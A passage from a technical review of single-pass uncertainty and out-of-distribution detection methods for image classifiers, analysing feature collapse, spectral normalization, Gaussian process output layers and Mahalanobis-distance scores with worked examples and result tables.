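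The guarantee requires the coefficient a to be below 1, but most image experiments use larger values. Smith and colleagues put the typical range at 3 to 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used 0.95 for small problems but 3 for CIFAR-10, which was about the lowest value that kept good accuracy. When Postels and colleagues tuned the coefficient for several methods, they mostly settled on 6 or 7. Once a reaches 1, the lower bound is zero, and the block can learn g(x) = −x, which maps every input to the same point.

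Batch normalization weakens the constraint further. This common layer divides each channel of the previous layer's output by its standard deviation and multiplies the result by a learned number. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks, and that 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. Batch normalization can also undo spectral normalization in the layer before it. Halving that layer's weights halves the standard deviation of its output, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the original values. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, the layers that apply small filters across the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore normalize the batch normalization layers as well, which caps the stretch of the whole network. For most convolutions, however, they use an estimate that can be lower than the true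 norm.

Smith and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle, which is that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz. A typical network reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 or 640 features. With 640 features, every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features practically unchanged. One can move far from the original image with almost no change in its features by taking many such steps and recalculating the directions each time. For a fixed total distance, halving the step size roughly halves the total change in the features, so that change can be made as small as one likes.

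Liu and colleagues accept this and call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". They tune the coefficient to balance distance preservation against the network's flexibility. In practice, spectral normalization makes the network more likely to preserve distances but does not guarantee it.

### Reversible networks

A reversible network does not lose dimensions, because its features determine its input exactly. In the two-number problem, its features would have to record x₂ as well as x₁. But it could still shrink x₂ by a factor of a million, so a useful lower bound also requires a limit on shrinkage.

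van Amersfoort and colleagues combined a reversible feature extractor with DUQ's output layer and got good results on the crescents. On larger problems, they could not obtain both strong accuracy and good uncertainty. Reversible networks cannot discard pixels along the way, so they need a great deal of memory. The researchers took their failure as a sign that reducing dimensions is an important part of why ordinary image networks work, although it is also what breaks the guarantee.

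### What happens without the constraint

Training the same method with and without a constraint gives the most direct evidence for the constraint. The table shows AUROCs from the two papers by van Amersfoort and colleagues. SV-DKL and GPDNN are earlier versions of deep kernel learning.

| Method | Training data | Novel data | Unconstrained | Constrained | Same feature extractor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
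| DUQ | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.861 | 0.927 | Yes |
| DUQ | FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.948 | 0.955 | Yes |
| SV-DKL | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.498 | 0.959 | No |
| GPDNN | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.876 | 0.958 | No |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a constraint can help. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which had an AUROC of 0.906. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the varied images within each CIFAR-10 class encourage the network to collapse more of their differences. The gain on FashionMNIST was no larger than the variation between runs. With the heavier penalty used for CIFAR-10 (λ = 0.5), the AUROC on FashionMNIST fell to 0.932, lower than with no penalty.

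The improvement for SV-DKL was much larger, from chance to 0.959, but the architecture changed along with the constraint. The unconstrained version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained version used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization. The Wide ResNet was also about two percentage points more accurate. In the same paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.932 for a Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no constraint, so much of the improvement could come from the better network. Training SV-DKL on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization would have separated the two effects.

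### Does a stronger constraint work better?

If these methods work because of the constraint, tightening it should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training four methods on handwritten digits at different constraint strengths. They then rotated the test digits in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions. The measure is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. The table shows its correlation with constraint strength, computed from the values (Pearson) and from their ranks (Spearman).

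| Method | Constraint | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Gaussian densities (Mukhoti and colleagues) | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For DUQ and MIR, a larger setting means a stronger constraint. For the two methods with spectral normalization, a larger coefficient means a weaker one, and Postels and colleagues do not specify whether they reversed the signs to account for this. If they did not, a tighter constraint went with better uncertainty estimates for the Gaussian densities and worse ones for SNGP. If they did, it was the other way round. Either way, the same constraint was associated with better results in one method and worse results in the other. For DUQ, a heavier penalty clearly went with worse uncertainty estimates,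 and the penalty weight that minimised its validation loss was zero.

Only MIR improved consistently as its constraint became stronger. It trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the features, which forces the features to retain information beyond the label, and it does not use distances. Postels and colleagues also tested detection of clothing images and characters from other alphabets, and again found that the strength of the distance constraints made no clear difference.

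These results are a serious problem for the claim that distance preservation drives performance, but they do not test the theorem. The spectral coefficients ranged from 1 to 15, so none was low enough for the lower bound to apply. Postels and colleagues used a small feature extractor with three hidden layers of 100 units and do not mention residual connections. Without those connections, there is no lower bound at any coefficient. The main measure also concerned mistakes on rotated digits rather than novel inputs.

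Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is the distance that spectral normalization preserves. This is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which they consider meaningless for images. For example, shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes nearly every pixel but not what the picture shows, while replacing a small object in the background may change few pixels and matter much more. Liu and colleagues define their constraint with a distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as similarity of meaning for sentences, but spectral normalization does not use such a distance, so the objection still applies.

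### Preserving broad patterns instead of pixels

Smith and colleagues offer a partial answer to these problems. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form its broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form its fine detail. When a convolutional network shrinks an image, it applies a filter and then keeps only some of the pixels, such as every second one. This step degrades fine detail but can preserve low frequencies. A network that halves the image's width and height twice can still represent frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum.

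Smith and colleagues' theorem gives residual blocks a lower bound on the distance between the low-frequency parts of two images. It requires a < 1, and the difference between the images must consist mainly of low frequencies. The second condition is needed because the ReLU mixes frequencies when it sets part of the image to zero. To extend the bound to a whole network, this condition must also hold at every intermediate layer, which they could not prove.

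In the paper's tests on FashionMNIST, the condition held for 86% of the input images but, depending on the layer, for only about 18% to 54% of the intermediate results. The theorem's conclusion held much more often. With coefficients below 1, the trainable part of every block shrank the low-frequency distance in every case tested, so it could not have cancelled the original distance completely. With a coefficient of 6, it shrank the distance in at least 92% of cases. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar.

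However, networks with no spectral normalization did nearly as well. The property held in 86% of cases in one block and practically always in the others. This suggests that the residual architecture, rather than the constraint, is mainly responsible for the property, which may be why the constraint's strength makes so little difference. The check is also lenient, because it tests only whether each block preserves some distance, not how much.

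Smith and colleagues also created collapse deliberately. Their algorithm starts from an image and changes it in random steps, removing from each step the part that would move the features away from those of the original. It found images that differed considerably from the original but had nearly the same features. Adding a filter after every block to remove fine detail prevented such changes in the low frequencies but greatly reduced accuracy.

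Their account explains why a network might separate house numbers from animals, since the two differ in broad shape and colour. It gives less reason to expect success with near-OOD inputs. Low-frequency distance ignores fine noise but is still a distance between pixels, and an unfamiliar animal may differ from a familiar one mainly in the texture of its fur.

### Reading earlier layers

Another approach lets features collapse in the last layers and uses those from earlier layers instead. TULIP, a method from Benkert and colleagues, combines the outputs of several intermediate layers and feeds them into approximate Gaussian processes. The network still runs only once. They report that TULIP matched or outperformed other single-pass methods on standard benchmarks, and also did well with unbalanced classes, complex architectures and CT scans.

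Benkert and colleagues' theoretical support for this approach is weaker than it looks. They prove that if the first layer never maps two different inputs to the same output, some weighted sum of the distances in the different layers equals the distance between the inputs. This is easy for a single pair of inputs, since the first layer's distance can be rescaled, but one fixed set of weights need not work for all pairs. For example, if the first layer cubes a single number and later layers output a constant, no fixed set of weights recovers the original distances. The first layer must also resist collapse, and they suggest applying spectral normalization there, which carries the same risks on a smaller scale.

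Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose the layer by measurement and do not retrain the network. They draw on neural collapse, the tendency of features within each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. For each layer, they calculate two quantities from familiar data:

- the variance of the features within classes as a share of their total variance, which is close to zero in a collapsed layer;
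- the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class centre.

They pick the layer with the highest accuracy among those where the variance share is above 0.2, sometimes adding a neighbouring layer. They then compress its output and use it to fit a Gaussian density for each class, which detects novel inputs, and a linear classifier, which makes predictions.

On CIFAR-10, the features of a ResNet-50 with spectral normalization collapsed only at the final layer by this measure. Without spectral normalization, they collapsed earlier, but some layers before the collapse classified about as well as the last one. Spectral normalization may therefore mainly delay collapse. If so, using features from an earlier layer would achieve much the same without retraining.

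The detection results fit this explanation but come from an easy test. Jimenez and Katzfuss trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and used clothing images as the novel inputs. For VGG-16, which has no residual connections, using features from an earlier layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. For ResNet-18, the AUROC was already 0.99 with the ordinary features, which left little room for improvement, and it stayed at 0.99 with spectral normalization or an earlier layer. Spectral normalization lowered the ResNet's AUROC for separating ambiguous digits from clear ones from 0.97 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the earlier layer.

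On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.023 to 0.005, while spectral normalization left it at 0.022. Accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.8%. The new linear classifier also accounts for uncertainty in its own weights, so the smaller gap may not be due entirely to the choice of layer.

Both quantities used to select the layer are computed from familiar data, so they cannot establish that the layer responds to an unfamiliar change. Suppose the two-number problem had a third, irrelevant number, x₃. A layer that kept only x₁ and x₃ would classify well, and its features would vary a lot within each class, but it would still give (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same features whenever x₃ was the same.

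## Variance from the inverse feature covariance and Gaussian process layers

DUQ scores an input by its distance to one centre per class, regardless of how many training examples lie near that centre. Bayesian regression on the same features gives a score that depends on that number. A Gaussian process layer extends this score to measure closeness to the training data.

### The score from Bayesian linear regression

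Write φ(x) for the D features that the output layer receives, and suppose for now that they are fixed. Bayesian linear regression models each target as y = φ(x)ᵀβ plus noise with variance s². Before training, every weight in β has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s²/λ. Combining this prior with the N training examples gives

log p(β | data) = −(1/2s²) [Σᵢ (yᵢ − φ(xᵢ)ᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖²] + constant

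This is quadratic in β, so the weights still have a normal distribution after training. Their covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, with the sign reversed. If Φ is the matrix with one training feature vector per row, that covariance is s²(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹. The prediction φ(x)ᵀβ is a weighted sum of these uncertain weights, so its variance is s² times

score(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x)

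Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. The training set has 100 feature vectors of length 1 along the first axis and one along the second. Then ΦᵀΦ + λI has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Test feature vector | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| (10, 0) | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01/2 = 0.005 |

In the first two rows, the score falls with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The direction with one training example scores about fifty times higher than the direction with a hundred. Adding a second example in the first direction would lower its score from 0.5 to 0.33.

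The last two rows show a weakness of the score, which grows with the square of the feature vector's length. A long vector in the most familiar direction gets the highest score in the table, and a short vector in the rare direction gets the lowest. Long vectors may well deserve a high score. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation of a library for networks that predict physical simulations, describes unusual length as often the strongest sign of an unusual input. But an unusually short vector could also be a sign of one, and shortening a vector always lowers this score.

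The score does not use the training labels, so changing them would not affect it if the features stayed the same. In a real network, the labels affect the score indirectly because they determine which features the extractor learns.

### From regression to a Gaussian process

A standard matrix identity, the Woodbury identity, gives the same score in another form:

score(x) = (1/λ) [k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k]

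Here k(x, x′) is the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). The vector k contains the inner products between x and each training example, and the matrix K contains those between all pairs of training examples. The vector (0, 1) above has a non-zero inner product with only one training example, so its score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, as before.

This form needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs, so one can replace the inner product with a radial basis function of the distance between feature vectors, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), where h(x) is the feature vector from the extractor. The resulting expression, multiplied by λ, is the variance of a Gaussian process. Every input now has k(x, x) = 1, so an input no longer scores highly just because its feature vector is long. The score depends instead on whether any training examples lie nearby in feature space.

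With a single training example and λ = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the example itself, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Beyond that it levels off at 1, its value before training. The variance can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs but barely distinguishes distant inputs from even more distant ones.

The exact calculation is hard to use on large datasets because inverting K takes time proportional to N³, and K has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The formula also assumes numerical targets with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't directly apply to class labels.

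### Random features and the Laplace approximation in SNGP

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, which uses approximations to get around both obstacles and also applies spectral normalization to the feature extractor.

The first approximation replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. SNGP passes the feature vector h through a layer with fixed random weights W, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fixed random shifts b, drawn evenly from 0 to 2π:

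φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

This works because of a property of cosines. For one random row w of W and one shift b,

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over the random shifts, and the other term averages to exactly exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) over the random weights. The inner product of two vectors of random features therefore approximates the radial basis function, and the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with D features, which requires inverting only a D-by-D matrix. SNGP uses D = 1,024, and Liu and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to this number.

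The second approximation deals with class labels. The Laplace approximation treats the distribution of the output weights as normal, centred on their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the second derivatives of the loss at that point. With two classes, the matrix to invert is

λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. It differs from the regression matrix only in the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An example with a prediction of 50% has a weight of 0.25, while one with a prediction of 99.9% has a weight of about 0.001.

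Because of these weights, the variance distinguishes training data from unfamiliar inputs less well as a network that already fits its training data almost perfectly becomes more confident on it. Suppose 5,000 training images of one class have nearly identical features, and λ = 1. If the network assigns each image's class a probability of 99.9%, the weights add up to about 5, and the variance for these images is 1/6, or about 0.17. At 99.99%, the weights add up to only about 0.5, and the variance rises to 0.67, closer to the variance of about 1 for an entirely unfamiliar input.

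With many classes, SNGP saves memory by sharing one matrix among them. It weights each example by p*(1 − p*), where p* is the example's largest class probability. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on those of the individual classes, although Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Every other class has a probability of at most p* and at most 1 − p*, so no class's own weight can exceed p*(1 − p*). Larger weights mean a smaller variance, so the shared matrix tends to understate uncertainty.

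### Updating the covariance

SNGP trains the extractor and output weights by ordinary gradient descent. In the last pass through the training set, it starts from λI, adds each batch's contribution and inverts the total once at the end. Strictly, the extractor should stay frozen during this pass, because the sum would otherwise mix features from different versions of the network. Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference, probably because the features had already settled.

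For an endless stream of data, they suggest a moving average, which multiplies the old matrix by 1 − m and adds m times the new batch's contribution. The matrix then settles at the size of a typical batch's contribution, so the variance no longer falls as data accumulate. The λI term also decays toward zero, which leaves nothing to limit the variance in directions without data.

### How the variance lowers confidence

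For a new input, one pass through the network gives the logits and the variance v = φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the inverted matrix. SNGP divides all the logits by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax, which approximates the average softmax output over the uncertain logits. Drawing random logits and averaging their softmax outputs gave similar results, also without further passes through the network.

The table shows the effect on two logits of 4 and 0.

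| Variance | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 96.7% |
| 10 | 85.8% |
| 100 | 65.3% |

Dividing all the logits by the same factor never changes the predicted class. With the kernel above and λ = 1, the variance cannot go much above 1, so on its own it would lower the probability by only 1.5 points. SNGP can multiply the kernel by a larger amplitude, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out familiar data. In an exact Gaussian process, the logits also shrink towards zero far from the training data, which makes the probabilities more even whatever the variance.

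Liu and colleagues tested the Gaussian process layer and spectral normalization separately, which shows how much each contributes. The table gives AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset is the near set for the other.

| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against near set | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against near set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
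| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the Gaussian process layer. The extra gain from spectral normalization on CIFAR-100 against SVHN was smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.02. The layer helped much more in detecting house numbers (SVHN) than in detecting similar photographs, where the gain on CIFAR-100 was negligible.

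### Should a classifier give up on unfamiliar inputs?

Liu and colleagues use a minimax argument to justify lowering confidence far from the training data. They look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. Training examples determine the right probabilities only on the training support, the region where the training source produces inputs. Elsewhere, they assume the true label could be anything and treat prediction as a game in which nature picks the label that gives the model the largest loss.

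Under the logarithmic loss, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class. With ten classes, a uniform prediction of 10% each has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 whatever the true class is. Any other prediction gives some class less than 10%, so its loss is higher than 2.30 if that class is the true one. For example, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a worst-case loss of 4.61. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of losses.

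The proof is sound, but real labels are seldom adversarial. Liu and colleagues concede this in a footnote, with the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier given an image of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. "Truck" is a sensible answer, but a uniform prediction would give it no more probability than any other class.

Their own results show how much worse a uniform prediction could be. On CIFAR-10 test images degraded by effects such as noise and blur, an ordinary network still classified 79% correctly. Suppose a model gave 79% to that network's top class and spread the other 21% evenly over the remaining nine. Its average loss would be 0.98, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction. The argument gives no rule for where the training support ends, so it doesn't settle whether degraded images still belong to it. The argument is strongest when a wrong guess would do serious harm, as in their example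 of a cancer model that might recommend treatment for the wrong type of cancer.

The proof assumes that the input belongs to one of the ten classes, which is false for a house number. A uniform prediction can serve as a makeshift "none of these" for such inputs, but the proof does not show that it is the best response.

From the minimax result, Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model must be "distance aware", meaning that its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Their formal definition uses the average distance to all training examples, which cannot be what they intend. If half of the data lie at −10 and half at 10, the average distance is 10 from both the empty point 0 and the training point 10, so a model that met the definition would be equally uncertain at both. A Gaussian process, their main example of a distance-aware model, does not meet the definition, because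 its variance is low at 10 and high at 0, which is the better behaviour.

### Inducing points in DUE

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the exact kernel and summarises the data instead. It uses a small number of inducing points, which are artificial examples in feature space. Training adjusts their positions and learns a normal distribution, with covariance S, for the values of the function at those points. The variance at an input x is

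v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

where k and K now contain kernel values for the inducing points instead of the training examples. The first term is the variance before training. The second subtracts what one would learn from knowing the function's values at the inducing points exactly, and the third adds some back because those values are themselves uncertain. Far from every inducing point, k is close to zero and v(x) returns to k(x, x), however many training examples there were.

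DUE maximises a lower bound on the probability of the training labels. The bound rises as the model fits the labels better and falls as it departs from the original Gaussian process. Using m inducing points reduces the main computation from N³ to m²N. DUE initialises these points at cluster centres of the training features and the kernel's length scale at the average distance between features.

Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and adding more did not significantly change accuracy or loss. One pass through the training set took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary softmax network. If each of the ten points lies in the cluster of one class, the variance depends mainly on the distance to the nearest class, much as in DUQ.

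The variance measures distance from the inducing points rather than from the data, so its quality depends on where those points are placed. NVIDIA, whose library offers layers of this type, warns that randomly placed points lie far from the real features. It recommends initializing the points from real features and limiting the length scale, because a kernel that is too smooth gives nearly the same variance everywhere. In one demonstration, NVIDIA trained a network to predict air pressure on the surface of fastback cars and then tested it on other body shapes. The variance stayed low on a notchback, which has a similar shape, and was highest around the extended roof and tailgate of an estate car.

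NVIDIA also cautions that the variance is not automatically the right size for an error bar, and that detection can come from other parts of a model. NVIDIA's layers predict a separate noise term, which also tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a good result for the total uncertainty does not show that the Gaussian process variance works.

### Variance that shrinks where there are no data

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object to SNGP mainly because of its random features. A linear model with D features can be uncertain in only D directions. Once the training data cover them all, every further example lowers the variance everywhere, including in regions with no data. An exact Gaussian process avoids this problem because its kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

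They demonstrate it with a regression on a single input variable, with a gap in the data between −3 and 3. When trained on 1,000 points, SNGP's output layer had a wide uncertainty interval in the gap. With 1 million points from the same source, the interval was as narrow in the gap as among the data. DUE's interval in the gap was about the same for both training sets.

*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) and other work on Gaussian processes call this variance starvation. In one of that paper's examples, predictions away from the data had visibly deteriorated with 2,000 random features and only 1,000 training points. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) found that random features severely underestimated the uncertainty of an exact Gaussian process on 5,000 points. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the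 Era of Deep Learning* (2024) concludes that a good approximation often needs far more features than training points, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) repeats the warning. SNGP, by contrast, has 1,024 features for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

How much this affects an image classifier depends on how its features are spread. If the random features of the training images were spread equally over all D directions, ΦᵀΦ would be about N/D times the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the regression score of any input, even one far from the training data, would then be 1/(N/D + 1), or 0.02 for CIFAR-10. An exact Gaussian process would give a distant input a score of 1. If the features instead form ten tight clusters, one per class, the data cover only about ten directions, however many images there are. A distant input overlaps with each cluster by chance,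 typically by about 1/√D = 0.03, which lowers its score by only about 1% in total. The Laplace weights reduce the effect further, because training examples that the model classifies confidently get little weight. The regression example has no such weights, so it probably exaggerates the problem for classifiers with well-separated classes.

Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 with a similar regression example. Their random-feature layer behaved much like an exact Gaussian process, apart from some ripples. The inducing-point model did worse because its predictions far from the data depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to the original zero mean. This comparison does not answer the objection about a million points, since an exact Gaussian process is practical only for fairly small training sets. They also tried a more accurate type of random feature in SNGP and saw no meaningful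 improvement.

Results on images do not settle the dispute. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE and 0.940 for SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and they attribute the difference to DUE's inducing points. But Liu and colleagues measured 0.960 for SNGP on the same datasets, also with a Wide ResNet. The two implementations of SNGP therefore differ by 0.020, which is slightly more than DUE's reported advantage of 0.018.

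### Gradients in place of features

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, extend the inverse-covariance score from the last layer to the whole network. Their score is

ΔᵀΣΔ

where Δ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. For the weights of a linear output layer, this gradient is simply φ(x), so the regression score is a special case. The usual choice for Σ is the inverse of the average outer product of the training gradients, divided by N. Other choices give the Laplace approximation or an estimate of how much the output would vary if one left out single training examples. The score also has an interpretation as a Mahalanobis distance between gradients.

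The method needs no change to the architecture or training, so one can add it to a trained network. However, it requires a gradient calculation for each input as well as the forward pass. For a network with a million weights, Σ would have a trillion entries, so Schmitt and colleagues keep only the diagonal in their experiments.

That simplification can lose the information the score depends on. If the earlier two-feature example is rotated by 45 degrees, the 100 common examples lie along one diagonal and the single rare one lies along the other. The full matrix still gives scores of 0.01 and 0.5, but the diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ + λI are now both 51.5, so a diagonal approximation gives both directions the same score of 0.019.

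Because the score uses gradients, it also applies to quantities computed from a network's output. For example, if a network predicts a 0.9 chance of surviving one year, and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The gradient of the ten-year chance is 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9 times the gradient of the one-year chance, so its standard deviation is also 3.9 times as large.

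Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on a reduced version of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network, for quantities such as rainfall and wind power. The method's variances tracked forecast errors about as well as those of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with less computation, although ensembles were best on average. Adjusting the weight of each layer on held-out data improved the results. The tests measured whether high variance goes with large errors on later years of weather, so they don't show whether the method can detect novel inputs.

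### Flow-based inducing weights

*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of inducing points to the network's weights, using a small matrix U to summarise the weights of a layer. Earlier methods of this kind give U a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues found that such a model's scores for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily. They replaced the normal distribution with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into a more complex distribution.

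To score an input, they multiply a layer's features by the gradient of the loss, using a pseudo-label in place of the unknown true label. They then measure how much of the resulting vector z lies outside the space spanned by the rows of U. This again takes a backward pass as well as a forward one. The part left over is

z − Uᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹Uz = λ(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹z

The inverse matrix on the right-hand side has the same form as the one in the regression score, but with the rows of U in place of the training features. The method is therefore closer to Bayesian linear regression than its name suggests.

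Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for a CIFAR-100 network against both house numbers and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is remarkable because the photographs in the two datasets are so similar, and SNGP reached only 0.798 on that pair with a different network. Their theory does not explain this result. They state that every novel input will score higher than every familiar one if a certain margin is more than twice an approximation error, but acknowledge that they cannot rigorously prove that this condition holds. More seriously, exchanging the familiar and novel sets would leave the condition unchanged but reverse the conclusion, so the condition cannot guarantee separation.

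## Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian density of features

DUQ and Gaussian process layers replace a network's output layer, so they require special training. The Mahalanobis distance can turn an ordinary trained classifier into a detector without retraining. It measures how far a feature vector lies from a mean, in units of the data's spread in each direction.

### Fitting the means and the covariance

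After training, one runs the whole training set through the network once and records the feature vectors. For each class c, one stores the mean μ_c of its feature vectors. One also stores a covariance matrix Σ, the average over all N training examples of

(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

where c is the class of example i. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input x to class c is

d_c² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

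and the novelty score is the smallest d_c² over the classes.

Suppose a class has two features, with mean (0, 0) and a diagonal covariance matrix whose diagonal entries are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so (2, 0) is a typical point, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the mean.

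The formula resembles the inverse-covariance score from Bayesian regression, but it measures distance from a class mean instead of from zero. Σ is also an average rather than a sum, so the distance does not shrink as the training set grows.

### A shared covariance, input perturbation and several layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this score for trained softmax networks. They justify it by a link between softmax and Gaussian distributions. If the features of each class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the log density of class c plus the log of its frequency π_c is

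w_cᵀf + b_c − ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + constant

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one computes class probabilities, leaving exactly a softmax layer. But that term becomes large when a feature vector is far from everything, so the softmax layer loses the information that a detector needs.

A softmax layer can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its accuracy does not show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues found indirect support for the Gaussian assumption when they assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with softmax.

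Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes every pixel of the input by a small amount ε, in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class, and then measures the distance again. They found that this widens the gap between familiar and novel inputs. The second computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. The table shows the effect for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers (SVHN).

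| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.939 |
| With input perturbation | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 0.984 |
| With both | 0.991 |

The perturbation requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the full version is not a single-pass method. More seriously, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 images from the training source and 1,000 from the same OOD source they were testing. They also tried tuning on artificially perturbed training images and concluded that performance held up. It did for some pairs of datasets, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.795 on that pair.

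The stored statistics also make it easy to add a class without changing the network. One computes the new class's mean and updates the shared covariance. When Lee and colleagues added half of the CIFAR-100 classes this way, they got a larger area under the curve of old-class against new-class accuracy (40.0%) than by retraining only the softmax layer (32.7%).

### One Gaussian per class in DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that Lee's method may have needed its refinements because nothing prevented feature collapse. Their own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), drops the perturbation, the extra layers and the tuning on OOD data. It trains a softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c to each class. The density of a feature vector z is the sum over classes, weighted by class frequency:

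q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here the large sigma denotes a sum. A low density indicates a novel input. The softmax layer still makes the predictions and provides a separate measure of ambiguity.

With D features, the log density of one class is

log N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) = −½ d_c² − ½ log|Σ_c| − (D/2) log 2π

where d_c² now uses that class's own covariance. The determinant |Σ_c| is the product of the variances along the class's principal directions, so it measures how much space the class occupies. The same probability spread over a larger space gives a lower density. With a shared covariance, the determinant term is the same for all classes and does not affect the ranking of inputs.

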